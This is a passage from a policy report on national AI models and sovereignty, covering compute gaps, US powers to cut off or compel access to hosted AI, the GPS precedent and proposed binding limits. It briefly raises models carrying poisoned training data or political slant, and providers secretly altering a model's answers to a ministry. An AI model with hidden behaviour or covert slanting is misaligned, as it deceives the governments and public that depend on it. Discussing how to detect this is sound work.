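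| Canada | Cohere, a private company that received up to C$240 million in public support for computing | Command A, 111 billion weights, March 2025 |
| South Korea | Several companies in a government competition | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 519 billion weights |
| Japan | The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body | A model with 172 billion weights, December 2024 |

It is hard to say how many months behind each project is, because a model's size is only a rough guide to its quality and developers often publish their own test results. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama models from 2024, which put it roughly a year behind other open models when it appeared, and further behind the best closed ones. The leading Chinese open models trailed the best American ones by about four to eight months in 2026. Most national projects have much less computing power than the Chinese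 developers, so they are probably further behind.

Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 80 times as much computation as training Apertus, which was released two months later. Training a model takes about six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 calculations. The research group Epoch AI put the figure for Grok 4 at around 5 × 10^26. American developers have continued to build larger data centres since then.

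The EU wants to narrow this gap by sharing computers. Under the proposed Act, the Commission could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool their computing time. The EU would contribute at least as much computing time as they do, if it had the capacity. The European Economic and Social Committee advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its paper *Cloud and AI Development Act* supports the goal of reducing dependence but calls for the financing to be "secured rather than assumed".

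Governments also disagree about how much foreign technology their national projects can use. South Korea's government dropped the internet company Naver from its competition in January 2026, after finding that Naver's model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Two months earlier, Singapore's public AI programme had used Qwen as the base for a version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages. Singapore got a stronger model for less money, but has to trust a developer whose training data it cannot see.

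### The case against building at home

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues against this strategy in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. His department has an interest here because it promotes American AI abroad, as Rubio's July cable showed. But some objections to national projects do not depend on American interests.

Cost is the most serious objection. Chavez warns that European sovereignty policies could mean "years and billions of euros spent for an uncertain return", and lost progress while other countries use better technology. A hospital that has to use a weak national model is worse off every day, whereas a cut-off may never happen. Building a national model also removes only part of the dependence. Apertus, like most national models, was trained on Nvidia chips, so a country still needs American hardware to train its next model.

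A government can also protect itself against cut-offs and compelled access by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, without training one itself. A national model adds little protection beyond this while other countries keep publishing good models, but it becomes more valuable if they stop. The Chinese government's draft export controls make that more plausible.

The best argument for a national model is that its developers can let outsiders check it for hidden behaviour. The Swiss developers of Apertus published its training data and methods along with its weights, so outsiders can look for poisoned documents or a political slant, which they cannot do with Kimi or Claude. A country with its own developers also keeps people who know how to test, repair and retrain foreign models. A modest public model and a skilled team would provide these benefits without matching Fable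 5.2, at a small fraction of the cost of competing with the leading companies.

SK Telecom's experience suggests that governments and companies will want both their own national models and the best American ones. It built one of the largest national models, and a few months later it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing to use Mythos on its own security flaws.

### What allies have asked of Washington

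After the June order, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for "trusted partners", meaning allied governments and companies that had passed security checks. EU officials later asked for the same. Chavez concludes that, under real pressure, allies would rather have governed access to American technology than stop using it.

No general agreement on such a channel is publicly known. The order's withdrawal on 30 June removed the immediate problem, and foreign bodies such as ENISA then negotiated access to Mythos 5 one at a time.

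The EU also sought a guarantee when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI, but did not get one. The refusal weakens Washington's argument that its partners have no reason to build their own technology, because the US is asking them to rely on its suppliers without promising to keep supplying them.

The United Arab Emirates did better. Under an AI partnership between the two governments, the Trump administration promised the country continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working group met in the spring of 2026. The promise is a useful precedent because it links supply to conditions both sides know in advance. But it covers chips, not hosted models, and Chavez describes it as an assurance to a favoured buyer, with no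 force in law.

### The GPS precedent

The United States once gave up a power to degrade a service used worldwide. Its military runs the GPS satellites, and for years it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it for precise targeting. President Clinton ended this practice, known as Selective Availability, in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became several times more accurate.

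At that point the satellites could still degrade the signal, so a later president could have reversed the decision with an order. In 2007 the US government committed to building future satellites without that capability. The later commitment deserves more trust because breaking it would require new satellites.

Hosted AI has no close equivalent to a satellite built without the switch. A provider needs the power to close accounts for its ordinary business, so it will always be able to close a ministry's account. The US government could give up the capability only by letting customers hold their own copies of a model, as they do with open weights or an air-gapped installation. For any other AI service, a promise of restraint would leave the capability in place, as the decision of 2000 did.

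The European Union spent many billions of euros building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, rather than trust the United States not to restrict GPS. Most modern phones now use both systems. Galileo gives Europe a real alternative if the United States does restrict GPS, but AI models need improving far more often than a navigation signal does.

### Chavez's proposal for binding limits

Chavez proposes that the United States keep both the kill switch and compelled access but accept rules on their use against allies. The rules would protect partners that meet security commitments of their own, and would concentrate on systems the public depends on, such as hospitals. For cut-offs, he suggests that the US government should:

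- act only on listed grounds, such as sanctions evasion, theft of model weights or a serious security breach;
- normally give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem;
- try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover;
- keep AI systems running where essential public services rely on them;
- restrict particular uses or users where possible, instead of every foreigner at once.

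These rules would probably have changed the June order, though they might not have prevented it. Officials could have called the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards an emergency, and Chavez allows faster action in emergencies. But they would have had to justify a ban on all foreigners, and a hospital that relied on the model could have kept using it. The definition of an emergency would matter most, because a government that could declare one without showing evidence could avoid nearly every other rule.

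Chavez wants American investigators in criminal cases to request data from a foreign public body directly, or through its government, before they turn to its cloud company. The body would then know about the demand and could contest it. The Justice Department's 2017 guidance already recommends approaching business customers first, and the US could extend its existing agreements with Britain and Australia on cross-border demands.

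Advance notice would defeat the purpose of intelligence surveillance, so Chavez instead proposes that Congress write the limits and the review court from President Biden's 2022 executive order into law, and protect the court's members from dismissal. Outside supervision also has a precedent. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was taking Europeans' bank-transfer data from the SWIFT network, allied pressure led to European oversight of each request.

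Chavez would test the rules in the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales of American AI abroad. Each deal would bind the US government as well as the company. The company would have to provide protections such as customer-held keys and a way to move to another supplier. If the rules worked, Congress would make them permanent.

A provider could obey every rule on cut-offs and data and still secretly change how its model answers a ministry's questions. To address this, governments would need separate commitments, such as a ban on ordering companies to alter their models secretly and a right for allied inspectors to examine the weights.

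### Why a revocable promise is weak

A president can promise not to use the laws that allow cut-offs and data demands, but that president or a successor can withdraw the promise in a day, while the laws stay in force until Congress changes them. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI executive order on his first day back in office. A ministry that builds its work around an American model for ten years will depend on what presidents decide over at least two more terms, so a promise from the current administration covers only part of the risk.

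A revocable promise still has some value, because if the US broke its "ironclad" commitment to the Emirates without a good reason, other buyers would doubt every similar assurance. But the US is most likely to break such a promise in a serious dispute, when an ally needs it most and a president may care less about reputation.

An act of Congress would be much harder to undo. It would still leave room for argument in an emergency, and courts usually defer to the president on national security. Congress would also have to limit powers it has given presidents for decades, and the foreigners who would benefit cannot vote.

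The EU's purchasing rules could give Washington a reason to accept binding limits on cut-offs. Chavez suggests that such limits would give the European Commission grounds to admit American providers to level 3, making them eligible for public contracts they would otherwise lose. If the US later broke the limits, the Commission would have to suspend or withdraw its approval. American companies would then lose access to those contracts, so they could be expected to lobby against a cut-off.

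But the two plans currently conflict. The Act requires that the foreign country have no measures to make a provider disrupt its service, while Chavez would keep such measures for emergencies and serious breaches. To accommodate Chavez's plan, the Commission would have to relax its condition or interpret it generously. Chavez argues that if American services under binding limits still could not qualify, the levels would be disguised industrial policy. European governments could fairly answer that even a limited kill switch can cut off a service, and that they may want to keep their most sensitive work beyond its reach.
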